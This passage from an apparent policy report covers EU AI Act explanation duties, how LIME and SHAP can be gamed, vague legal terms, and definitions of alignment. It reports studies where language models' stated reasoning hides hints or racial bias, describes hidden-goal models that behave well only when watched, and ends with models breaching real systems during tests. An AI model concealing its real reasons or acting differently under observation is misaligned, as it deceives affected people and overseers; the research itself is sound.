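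The original proposal is the best evidence that standards were nonetheless the main reason for the delay. The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the new dates only as a final limit. Parliament and the Council made the dates fixed instead. This gives companies certainty, but the duties will start in December 2027 even if the transparency standard is late again. The EU's wider drive to reduce burdens on business made a postponement politically easier, and the Forum describes the omnibus as part of that drive.

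Providers could comply with the Act without standards, because it lets them interpret its requirements themselves. Similarly, companies had to obey the GDPR from May 2018 without a standard for "meaningful information". Standards offered providers protection from the consequences of a wrong interpretation, which they wanted partly because the Act does not state how much transparency is sufficient. Its requirements on accuracy, data and risk management have the same gap, so the word "transparency" was only partly responsible for the delay. Nothing in the omnibus identifies it as the cause.

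Most of Article 50 kept its original date of 2 August 2026. Providers that already had generative systems on the market received four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark synthetic content.

The date from which Article 86 applies is harder to establish. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from the Austrian social affairs ministry, gave it as 2 August 2026, but that was before the omnibus. The omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on paper the right has applied since that day. But it concerns decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that legislators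 would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay her right.

Even if she won that argument, her claim could fail because of the system's age. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts a bank from Article 86 for every scoring system it uses today, even after December 2027, unless the design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply. The recital on this exemption discusses placing products on the market and does not mention explanations, so a court might read the exemption more narrowly. Until one does, a person refused a loan by an existing system has a much safer claim under the GDPR, provided the decision was automated.

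## Can firms choose the explanation that suits them?

A company that has to explain an automated decision usually chooses how to produce the explanation. The GDPR requires "meaningful information" and the AI Act requires the "main elements" of a decision, but neither specifies a method. US credit rules are more specific but still let lenders choose between methods. The choice of method can change the reasons a person receives, even when the company makes no mistake and says nothing false.

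### How LIME and Shapley values work

LIME and SHAP are two popular methods that give each input a number for its influence on a single result. LIME fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one case, as in the first loan example. It looks for the formula g that makes this total as small as possible, where f is the model and x′ stands for each altered copy of the application:

Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

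The square brackets contain the gap between the model and the formula. The weight π(x′) is larger for copies that resemble the real application, and Ω(g) penalises formulas with many terms. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) note in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that LIME defines closeness and complexity by rule of thumb. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as "near this case", and a different decision can produce a different formula.

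SHAP uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. The inputs are the team and the model's output is the winnings. The share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i. v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is what input i adds to that set. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The result is input i's average contribution over all orderings. The Wells Fargo method for credit notices works this way.

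Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, or axioms. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), these include giving nothing to an input that never changes the result and making the shares add up to the total. This makes the method sound authoritative, but most models can't run with inputs missing, so someone has to choose replacements, usually values from a baseline applicant or a group of them. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that different ways of applying the formula give such different results that its uniqueness is "meaningless".

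### One refusal with two explanations

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant only if she has both high debt and short employment. Let A be 1 for high debt and B be 1 for short employment, and let each be 0 otherwise. The model is f = A × B, where 1 means refusal. This applicant has both, so f = 1.

The first comparison is with someone who has neither problem. Adding her high debt first leaves the result at 0, and then adding her short employment raises it to 1. In the other order, employment adds 0 and debt adds 1. Averaging the two orders gives each factor 0.5.

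She can also be compared with someone who has high debt but has been employed for years. Switching to her debt level changes nothing, because both have high debt. Switching to her employment record changes the result from 0 to 1, whichever is switched first, so short employment gets 1 and debt gets 0.

| Baseline applicant | Share for high debt | Share for short employment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.5 | 0.5 |
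| High debt only | 0 | 1 |
| Short employment only | 1 | 0 |

All three rows are correct, but the applicant would act on them differently. Fixing either problem would have got her the loan. If the lender's letter names only her employment, she may wait a year to reapply, even though she could pay off a credit card and reapply next month.

In practice, SHAP often averages over a comparison group. If 80% of the group have only high debt and 20% have neither problem, debt gets 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and employment gets 0.9. The lender can shift these numbers by changing who is in the group. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with two population groups. Comparing a person with her own group instead of with everyone moved almost all the credit from one input to the other.

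In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) don't consider it a defect that attributions change with the baseline, because different baselines suit different questions. They object to hiding the baseline or presenting the result as the only correct one.

### How often explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies, 21 of whom had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One data scientist recalled a loan denial in which one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the denial and another as a reason against it.

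The researchers then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants and loan applicants, and on news articles and photographs. The defendants came from a dataset on COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. For a neural network with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 inputs, and on the news articles. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings.

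In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people from universities and companies to choose between conflicting explanations. About a third of the answers favoured a method for its theory or because it was newer, and another third favoured whichever explanation matched the person's intuition. Of the fourteen participants who said they met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no solution, and only two suggested measuring which explanation fitted the model better. The sample is tiny, but choosing by intuition is worrying because it tends to filter out the strange rules that an applicant would most want to know about.

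Sarpong and Commey object that many of these methods measure different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly traces disagreement to how methods treat missing inputs and interactions between inputs, and looks for groups of cases where explanations agree. Engineers can use these differences to choose a method for a particular question, but a law that only requires "reasons" doesn't specify the question. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that the methods agree more often, although methods can agree and still be wrong.

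A company also influences its explanations when it chooses a model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used SHAP to compare models that made the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons, SHAP ranked the models' inputs very differently (a rank correlation below 0.5). Disagreement was much more common between different types of model, such as a linear formula and a set of decision trees, than within one type. For one defendant whom both models rated high-risk, the main reason was prior convictions in the tree model and age in the linear formula. The 0.5 threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the result suggests that a company could determine, before it refuses anyone, which reasons people will receive.

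### When the company has something to hide

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, in which the explainer and the recipient want different things. A bank has little incentive to choose a revealing explanation if it expects a rejected customer to use it in a discrimination claim.

To test how far a dishonest company could go, Slack and colleagues built models that decided purely by race, or by sex for loans, and disguised them. LIME ranked an innocuous input as the main reason in every test case for two crime datasets and in 91% of cases for loans. The disguise worked less well on SHAP, particularly when it used two decoy inputs instead of one. With two decoys, it removed race as the top reason in only 67% and 71% of cases for the two crime datasets.

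The disguises had limits that a regulator could exploit. Those designed to fool SHAP changed some of the models' decisions, so the disguised models agreed with the originals only 75% to 91% of the time. Models designed to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP. A regulator who chooses the method after the company has submitted its model would therefore be harder to deceive.

A company may be able to change an explanation without disguising its model. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept the model fixed and changed only how they represented people's data. For one person in a US census dataset, age was the most important reason for the prediction, but it fell to fifth when they grouped ages into 12 bands. Merging certain racial categories reduced the importance of race almost to zero. Analysts group data like this all the time, so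 an outsider would struggle to prove that a company did it to hide something.

A newer study, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), found that routine grouping substantially changed the SHAP amounts in most cases but barely changed the order of the reasons, so a credit notice that lists reasons without amounts would usually stay the same. Deliberate grouping is a greater risk, since Hwang and colleagues found that bands chosen to hide the role of age generally hid it better than bands of equal width.

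Counterfactuals also give firms a lot of choice. Bordt and colleagues could generate more than 100 for every applicant in a German credit dataset, so a bank could pick one that draws attention away from a questionable rule. They conclude that an examiner who can run test cases through a model should ignore the company's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing refusal rates between groups.

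This is good advice for a regulator looking for discrimination. But the applicant can't run test cases, and a fair pattern of refusals wouldn't reveal that the lender had recorded somebody else's missed payment as hers. She still needs an explanation of her own case, preferably one that somebody else can check.

### What an honest explanation can reveal

Even an honest company may be unable to tell an applicant much about a complex model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the applicant knows what type of model the lender uses and what it decided in her case. It calls an explanation informative if it lets her rule out some way the model might treat other cases. The paper proves that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can produce the same SHAP values while treating other applicants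 in almost any way. SHAP becomes informative if the trees have a limited depth and the applicant knows this.

The Court of Justice has suggested that a counterfactual may be enough to explain an automated decision. Günther and colleagues show that an ordinary counterfactual for an unrestricted model reveals only how the model treats that one altered case. An applicant who learns that an income of 40 thousand would have got her the loan can't be sure that 41 thousand would. The nearest counterfactual is informative even for complex models, because no smaller change would have altered the decision. But the programs companies use search for a close counterfactual and don't guarantee that it is the closest.

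This is a demanding standard, because an explanation counts only if the applicant can draw a conclusion from it with certainty. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations that make a conclusion merely likely can still be useful for tasks like debugging. In practice, a lender's explanation should come with a guarantee about the model, for example that a higher income never lowers the score.

### Would interpretable models solve the problem?

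Cynthia Rudin objected to relying on explanations of black-box models for high-stakes decisions. She argued that an explanation that always matched the black box would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person receiving it can't tell whether their case is one of them. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. Her weaker alternative would require companies to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

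Rudin's claim about accuracy applies to data with meaningful inputs, such as age or income. Her example was a model with three short rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. The models that Krishna and colleagues trained for their study fit this pattern. On the COMPAS data, a simple statistical formula and a neural network were both 84% accurate. On the loan data, the formula was 74% accurate, the neural network 70%, and the best model, a collection of decision trees, 75%.

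These datasets are small, and the loan models were tested on only 200 applicants. A bank with millions of records might gain more from a complex model, and even one percentage point of accuracy could be worth a great deal to it. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, Douglas (2025) accepts that complex models tend to be more accurate but still wants to restrict fully automated decisions to interpretable ones. Bordt and colleagues think such a restriction might impede innovation. Rudin's weaker proposal would at least show regulators how much accuracy is at stake in each case.

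Interpretable models are hard to build for covering letters and medical scans, since nobody has a short list of rules for reading either. Building them also takes expert work, and a company that profits from a secret formula has little reason to pay for it.

Even with an interpretable model, a firm can still choose which reason to give. The rule f = A × B is very simple, yet the two baselines led to different reasons for the refusal. But if the lender publishes the rule, the applicant can see that fixing either problem would have been enough, whatever reason the lender states in its letter.

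### Asking a language model why

A company that uses a language model can easily produce an explanation by asking the model for one. Many models also write out their reasoning before answering, but experiments in 2025 showed that this text can omit what drove the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note saying which answer a professor favoured. When the hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. An applicant given reasoning like this would usually get a plausible argument that left out the deciding factor.

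A hiring experiment the same year came closer to the decisions that these laws cover. Adam Karvonen and a colleague asked language models to screen CVs that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex. When the models were given realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, but the models' written reasoning did not mention race or sex as a factor. An employer that gave this reasoning to a rejected candidate would be hiding discrimination, perhaps without knowing it.

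Other results are more encouraging. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A, and looked for models that justified the same answer to both. GPT-4o mini did this for 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never did when it reasoned at length. The evaluation group METR repeated the hint experiment with hints that took several steps to use, and found that the models' reasoning almost always revealed them. Written reasoning therefore seems more reliable when a model needs it to reach the answer, but a model can probably reject a CV without it.

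All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) suggests a more lasting reason for caution about separate explanation methods. Standard training rewards a model for correct predictions but doesn't ensure that the concepts or inputs such a method identifies are the ones the model used. The paper instead proposes building interpretability into the model during training.

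### What better drafting could fix

Legislators or regulators could remove much of a company's freedom to choose an explanation by specifying what it has to measure. They could ask for each factor's contribution to the result, or for the smallest change that would have altered it. In the debt example, a company required to report every change that would have reversed the refusal on its own would have had to give both reasons, whatever the baseline.

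If the law asks for contributions, it should also fix the baseline, or at least make the company state it. A rule could require lenders to compare refused applicants with those who only just passed, and to use the same comparison group for everyone. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for researchers that regulators could adapt. It covers the baseline, how the method treats missing inputs, how the analyst grouped the data, and the results of a fidelity test.

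A fidelity test could require the company to rerun the actual model on real past applications and check that the stated reasons affected the decisions as claimed. Testing only on invented applicants is risky, because the disguised models treated them differently from real people. The rule would also need a pass mark, or companies could meet it with a weak test. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) warns that unclear explainability rules could lead to this kind of "box-ticking".

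Outside access would help most against a company that wants to mislead. If the law names one method in advance, a company can design its model to look good under that method. An examiner who can query the model and apply a second method without warning makes this much harder. Bordt and colleagues caution that examiners would need considerable staff and money, and that manipulation would still be possible even with full access to the code and training data.

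Better wording can't solve the technical problems. When two factors cause a refusal only in combination, no experiment can determine each factor's true share. The 0.5 in the example comes from a rule for dividing credit, and a regulator can only choose a rule and apply it consistently. No current method can guarantee that a short explanation of an unrestricted neural network shows how it treats similar people, or that a language model's account of its reasoning is complete. A legislator who wants reliable reasons for every decision would therefore have to limit which models companies may use, as the CFPB tried to do in 2022.

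## Why do lawmakers leave key terms vague, and what does it cost?

Legislators can be specific about explanations when they want to be. A French decree lists what a public authority must disclose, and American lenders have had to give specific reasons since the 1970s. Most other laws that call for transparency or explanation leave the key terms vague. Legal scholars and sociologists have suggested several reasons, and they disagree about who benefits from the vagueness.

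### Reasons to leave a term open

H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher, argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that some vagueness is unavoidable. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly applies to a car, but may or may not apply to a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges "open texture". Legislators can't foresee every case, and they can't know what they would want in cases they haven't imagined. Whoever banned vehicles probably wanted a quiet park, but had never weighed quiet against a child's fun. Hart thought legislators who fix a word's meaning anyway decide future cases "in the dark".

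The phrase "logic involved" partly supports Hart. European legislators chose it in 1995, and a tight definition from that time might well have missed neural networks. But Hart's argument is about vagueness, so it doesn't justify the GDPR's ambiguity between general and individual explanations. That ambiguity was foreseeable, because a parliamentary committee had proposed a right to individual explanations.

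In *Rules Versus Standards*, the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow (1992) argues that the choice between rules and standards depends on cost. He defines a rule as a law that gets its content before people act, and a standard as one that gets it afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to use because people have to guess how a court will apply them and the court has to decide what they require.

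Suppose it would cost €2 million to write a rule settling exactly what a refused borrower should receive, and that leaving the question open costs lenders, applicants and courts an extra €5 per refusal. The rule becomes cheaper after 400,000 refusals. Lenders refuse people often and for similar reasons, so credit is a good subject for a precise rule. Medical software is more varied and changes faster, so a rule might cover few products before the regulator had to rewrite it.

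This comparison assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs, but often only the company knows how hard its model is to explain. A conditional standard, such as the OECD's "where feasible and useful", gives the company a reason to exaggerate that difficulty.

Vague words can also let people who disagree pass a law together. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for a settlement that leaves deeper principles open. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes two kinds. People may agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", while disagreeing about what it requires. Sunstein considers this kind crucial to writing constitutions. People may also agree on a particular practice while disagreeing about why it is right.

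Sunstein's earlier *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) stresses agreement on particulars. When people in a legal dispute disagree about an abstraction, they settle something more specific instead. This makes his theory awkward to use in defense of a word like "transparency". Under the 1995 account, legislators who couldn't agree on what transparency was for could have agreed on which documents had to be handed over.

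Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer offered a different defence in 1989, based on the early history of a zoology museum in Berkeley. Its scientists, amateur collectors and fur trappers wanted different things from the same animals. They still cooperated, partly through what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, things such as specimens and maps that all the groups recognised but each could use in its own way. "Explainability" might work similarly for engineers and lawyers.

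But the museum also depended on strict methods. Its director told collectors how to preserve an animal and what to record about where they found it. The 31 facts that American health record software had to display about predictive tools are much more like those instructions than the word "transparency" is.

### What firms can do with an open term

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination without defining it. In a 1992 article that drew on a survey of 346 organisations, she argued that employers get to work out what a law means when it is ambiguous, regulates procedures more than results, and is weakly enforced. Employers created visible signs of compliance, such as equal opportunity offices and written policies, which might or might not change whom they hired.

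In a 2011 study of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such policies and offices as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. Article 13 of the AI Act seems to meet all three of Edelman's conditions, because it doesn't define "sufficiently transparent", much of it concerns instructions and documentation, and most providers assess themselves.

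In her thesis, Söderlund worries that the word "transparency" has no fixed meaning. Following Busuioc and colleagues, she calls it a "floating signifier", a term that speakers can use to mean whatever suits them. She also draws on the legal scholar Ida Koivisto, who argues that powerful technology companies use the word's good reputation to look legitimate while avoiding the duties that should come with it.

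Söderlund's examples are X and Meta. X ran a "Transparency Center" on its website while the European Commission was investigating it for denying researchers access to public data. Meta claimed "industry-leading transparency" for political advertising in 2023. The Commission later opened an investigation into Meta that covered deceptive advertising, and noted that the company was withdrawing an election-monitoring tool without an adequate replacement.

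Those investigations were unfinished when she wrote. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over researchers' access to data. It could do this because the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, had turned "transparency" into specific duties, including access for researchers and a searchable archive of advertisements. A regulator can check whether a platform has such an archive, even if the word "transparency" is used vaguely elsewhere.

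These accounts lead to different expectations about what happens after a law passes.

| Account | Who supplies the meaning | How quickly | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open texture | Courts and officials | As hard cases arise | Yes, in published rulings |
| Standards | Whoever judges the conduct afterwards | Sooner where cases are common | Yes, in published rulings |
| Agreement on an abstract phrase | Later courts and regulators | The text comes quickly, the meaning slowly | They can see the text, but not what each side thought it meant |
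| Boundary objects | Each group, for its own use | At once | Only what the groups share, such as a form |
| Firms define compliance | Compliance staff, then judges who follow them | Before any court rules | They can see policies and offices, but not whether these work |
| Floating signifier | Whoever is using the word | It never settles | No, unless a law adds specific duties |

More than one account of why lawmakers leave terms vague can fit the same phrase. European judges eventually defined "meaningful information" in published rulings, as Hart would expect. But the main ruling took almost nine years, and in the meantime each insurer decided for itself what to tell its customers.

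### What reviews of many policies found

Judging whether vagueness is common requires looking at more than one phrase. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) compared official documents from 2018 onward from the EU, the US and the UK. They identified common themes and checked them against research on explainable AI. Their appendix lists 32 strategies, reports and laws (12 from the EU and 10 each from the US and the UK) and 16 standards or related papers, with some overlap.

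They concluded that policymakers often relied on "coarse notions" of explanation. Policymakers called for explainability without specifying who needed it or why. Even "end-users" was unclear, since it could mean the people who use an AI system (the bank's employee in the loan example) or the people who read its explanations (the applicant).

Some public bodies had defined explainability, but in non-binding documents. Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute published detailed guidance in 2020. The US standards agency NIST published two research papers on the subject in 2021, then included only a rough version of their ideas in its 2023 framework for managing AI risks. At the engineers' association IEEE, one group was drafting a guide to explainable AI while another drafted a standard. Nannini and colleagues plausibly attribute some of the confusion to poor coordination.

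They think ambiguity may help researchers by leaving room for new methods, but may harm the responsible use of explanations, because a company can choose whichever explanation is easiest to produce. They argue for these effects but don't measure them. They chose the documents they reviewed partly by relevance, and many were drafts, including the AI Act before Parliament had added its definitions. A review of documents also can't show how companies responded.

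Sloane and Wüllhorst (2025), in *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, covered more laws and counted what they required. They gathered 129 measures from Europe, the US and Canada, proposed or enacted between July 2016 and October 2023, and coded each one by hand. They found 157 transparency requirements of six kinds:

| Requirement | Share of the 157 |
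|---|---|
| Assessments of risk or impact | 35% |
| Disclosures, usually that AI is in use | 27% |
| Audits | 16% |
| Inventories of AI systems | 13% |
| Human involvement | 8% |
| Red teaming, in which testers look for hidden flaws | 1% |

Another 48 of the 129 measures had no transparency requirement. None of the six categories is an explanation of an individual decision, although the researchers may have counted some explanations as disclosures. A government department can learn a great deal from an impact assessment without a refused applicant learning anything. "Transparency" in these measures therefore covers activities with little in common except that they produce information for somebody.

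The sample is also mostly American, with 116 American measures, 11 European and two Canadian. The researchers could read European laws only in English or German. Because 55% of the measures were inactive or not yet enacted, the counts are better evidence of what legislators wanted than of what companies had to do.

Sloane and Wüllhorst note that legislators often fail to define audits clearly, and give New York City's 2021 law on hiring software as an example. The law does define a "bias audit", as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor that includes testing for unequal effects on different groups, although Sloane and Wüllhorst say it doesn't. But the law left the calculations to the city's later rules, and left employers to judge whether it covered their software.

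The second gap proved more serious. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and reported in 2024 that they had found audit results from only 18 and the required notices from 13. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and an employer can decide that its own software does neither. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law. Edelman's theory fits these results well, except that many employers didn't even produce the paperwork.

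Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper for a Canadian think tank, complain that the many related terms "frustrate and confuse" policy. They mainly object that policymakers rarely distinguish post-hoc explanations from models that are interpretable from the start, and they name a report from Canada's financial regulator as an exception. They also note that Canada's proposed AI law, which never passed, did not mention explainability, although the government's companion document did. A reader would have had to look outside the binding text to find it, as with the GDPR's recital.

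The distinction they want is useful, but they have a commercial interest in it. All three work for a company that develops machine learning, and an appendix presents a new technique for building explainable models. They also use the words inconsistently. They first offer a framework in which explainable AI can be either post-hoc or interpretable from the start, but later write that it refers "by definition" only to post-hoc methods.

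### What people working with the rules say

Two interview studies from 2025 give some idea of how specialists see vague wording. For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) contacted 50 people about the AI Act and interviewed the eight who agreed. Most worked in the private sector, in consulting, AI development or research.

Several participants said the Act doesn't specify what counts as transparent or interpretable. They feared that companies would adopt superficial explanations just to satisfy it, which one called "easy but ineffective solutions". Some wanted separate rules for each industry, or regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test their systems under a regulator's supervision.

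These were predictions, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply. The interviewers also asked directly about regulatory gaps, so it isn't surprising that participants named some. Participants also said that companies lack the necessary technical skills and that more interpretable models are often less accurate, and clearer wording wouldn't fix either problem.

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation from European universities and public institutions. Participants sorted 40 cards, each naming a way to explain or challenge an automated decision, and discussed the French system that scores families for benefit inspections. They broadly agreed on what explainability meant but differed over how to apply it. Some were thinking of a technical account of how the system works, while others were thinking of the norms and reasons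 behind its decisions, including who is responsible.

Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary object" for roughly this kind of shared idea with different local uses, but this one had not produced much cooperation. One participant said that the disciplines "are not talking to each other". The interviews also suggested that nobody had clearly divided the job of interpreting the Act's provisions among EU bodies, national authorities and the institutions that use AI. Groups can work with different meanings for years, but a welfare office still has to know whose meaning to follow.

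Some participants had belonged to the High-Level Expert Group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines in 2019. The group had borrowed its principles from medical ethics and replaced one of them, beneficence, with explainability. One member recalled that everybody considered explainability a fundamental requirement. Another admitted that the group had adopted as a principle "something that wasn't really possible 100%" because they thought it was important, partly for helping people contest decisions.

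This is unusually direct evidence that experts knew they were asking for something they couldn't fully deliver. However, it relies on what anonymous participants remembered several years later, and the guidelines were voluntary, so agreeing to them had few consequences. It also doesn't show that the group would have split over a precise definition.

### When broad wording helped

The best evidence for leaving terms open comes from enforcement. In January 2019, eight months after the GDPR began to apply, the French data protection authority fined Google €50 million. One reason was that Google's information about personalised advertising was not "easily accessible", since users sometimes needed five or six steps to find it. The GDPR set no maximum number of steps, but the authority could still enforce the requirement. It also found some of the descriptions too vague. The Council of State upheld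 the fine in June 2020.

The meaning of the same regulation's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" took much longer to settle. One difference is that "logic" was ambiguous, while "easily accessible" is only vague, so one clear failure was enough for a fine. The Google case also began with complaints that two campaign groups, including La Quadrature du Net, made on behalf of thousands of people, while most disputes about explanations involve a single person and a single refusal.

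Broad laws can also cover technology that lawmakers did not foresee. European data protection authorities have applied the GDPR to ChatGPT, which appeared more than six years after the regulation passed. Söderlund quotes their joint task force as saying that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked" to excuse a breach. A 2016 law that listed the techniques it regulated would probably have missed chatbots. But the terms that mattered most here, "processing" and "personal data", are broad without being unclear, because the GDPR defines them at length.

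In 1914 the US Congress banned "unfair methods of competition" and deliberately didn't list them. The legislators who settled the final text explained that there was "no limit to human inventiveness in this field", so they would have to keep starting any list again. Congress extended the ban to unfair treatment of consumers in 1938. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission used it against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

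Vague wording worked in these cases because a regulator had the power and the will to apply it. Vague duties lack that advantage when only individuals enforce them or when companies certify their own compliance.

### Deliberate vagueness or an oversight?

It is harder to find a transparency law that passed because its terms stayed vague. Legislators may choose a vague word because a precise one would lose votes, or they may not notice that a word has two meanings. The final text can look the same either way, so evidence of their intent has to come from the drafting record.

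When lawmakers deliberately leave a term undefined, the record usually shows that somebody proposed a definition, others objected, and the text went forward without it. The record from 1914 clearly shows such a choice, but the stated reason was Hart's, that nobody could foresee every case. To show that lawmakers reached agreement because they left a term vague, a historian would also need evidence that a definition would have prevented it, such as a government's instructions to reject any text that included one.

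Negotiators deliberately removed Parliament's two definitions of transparency from the AI Act's articles, but the record of their reasons is incomplete. They may have wanted to reach agreement, thought the definitions were bad, or preferred to leave the detail to technical standards. EU negotiators work from tables that set each institution's text beside the proposed compromise, and the EU's General Court ruled in 2018 that the public can in principle see these tables even while talks continue. The tables can show when a phrase disappeared, but they are less likely to show why. Learning that would take private notes or interviews with participants.

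Unnoticed ambiguity is harder to prove, because the main evidence is that nobody mentioned it. The phrase "such assessment" in the GDPR's Recital 71 looks like an editing accident, because it had been clear in Parliament's draft. It would help to find negotiators' notes that explained the phrase differently, with no sign that anyone had compared them.

Söderlund reports that while studying insurers' replies, she and her colleagues discovered that they disagreed about what the GDPR entitled customers to, even though they were specialists who had chosen to study that provision. Legislators who negotiate a long regulation in 24 official languages have many more chances to disagree without realizing it.

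Legislators who knowingly leave a term vague can plan for it. They can tell a regulator to publish guidance by a certain date, or ask for technical standards, as the EU did for the AI Act, although its transparency standard is late. When legislators don't notice an ambiguity, people discover it in a dispute, and the first person to bring a case may spend years finding out what the law meant.

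## What does "alignment" mean in policy, and what should a definition specify?

"Alignment" is entering policy with about as many meanings as "explainability" had in 2016. Broadly, an AI system is aligned if it pursues what it is meant to pursue, but people disagree about whose intentions or values decide that. Researchers use the word in at least four ways, so a law that used it without specifying which meaning applies would be ambiguous.

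Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher, wrote in 2018 that an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Because this definition only requires trying, an assistant that misunderstands an order can still be aligned.

AI companies often compare their models with a written specification instead. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a "Model Spec", and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a "constitution". Both describe how models should behave and whose instructions take priority when the developer, a business customer and a member of the public want different things. A model can follow its developer's specification and still refuse a customer's request.

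Other researchers want AI to act on human values. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out in 2020 that a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values can differ from one another. He thought the main difficulty was finding principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, since it is impractical to wait for them to agree on which principles are true.

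Finally, some researchers call a model "aligned" if it has no hidden goals that conflict with its apparent ones. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned that training might produce a model with goals of its own that behaves well only because it predicts that its developers would change it if it behaved badly. Good behaviour alone therefore can't show that a model is aligned in this sense.

### A debt collector's instruction

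Suppose a borrower has moved and stopped paying. An employee of a debt collection firm tells an AI agent, a model that can send messages and use software by itself, to pose as a delivery company and get the borrower's new address from her mother. The model's developer forbids this kind of impersonation.

| What the agent does | Operator's intent | Developer's specification | Human values | No hidden conflicting goals |
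|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies to the mother | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned, in most people's view | Unknown |
| Refuses and says why | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned, in most people's view | Unknown |
| Refuses because it suspects a test, but would lie otherwise | Misaligned | Looks aligned | Looks aligned | Misaligned |

The firm and the mother would disagree about whether the agent that lies is aligned. An observer who saw only one refusal could not tell the agent in the second row from the one in the third.

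Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Their assigned task conflicted with the interests of outsiders, who were harmed when the models carried it out.

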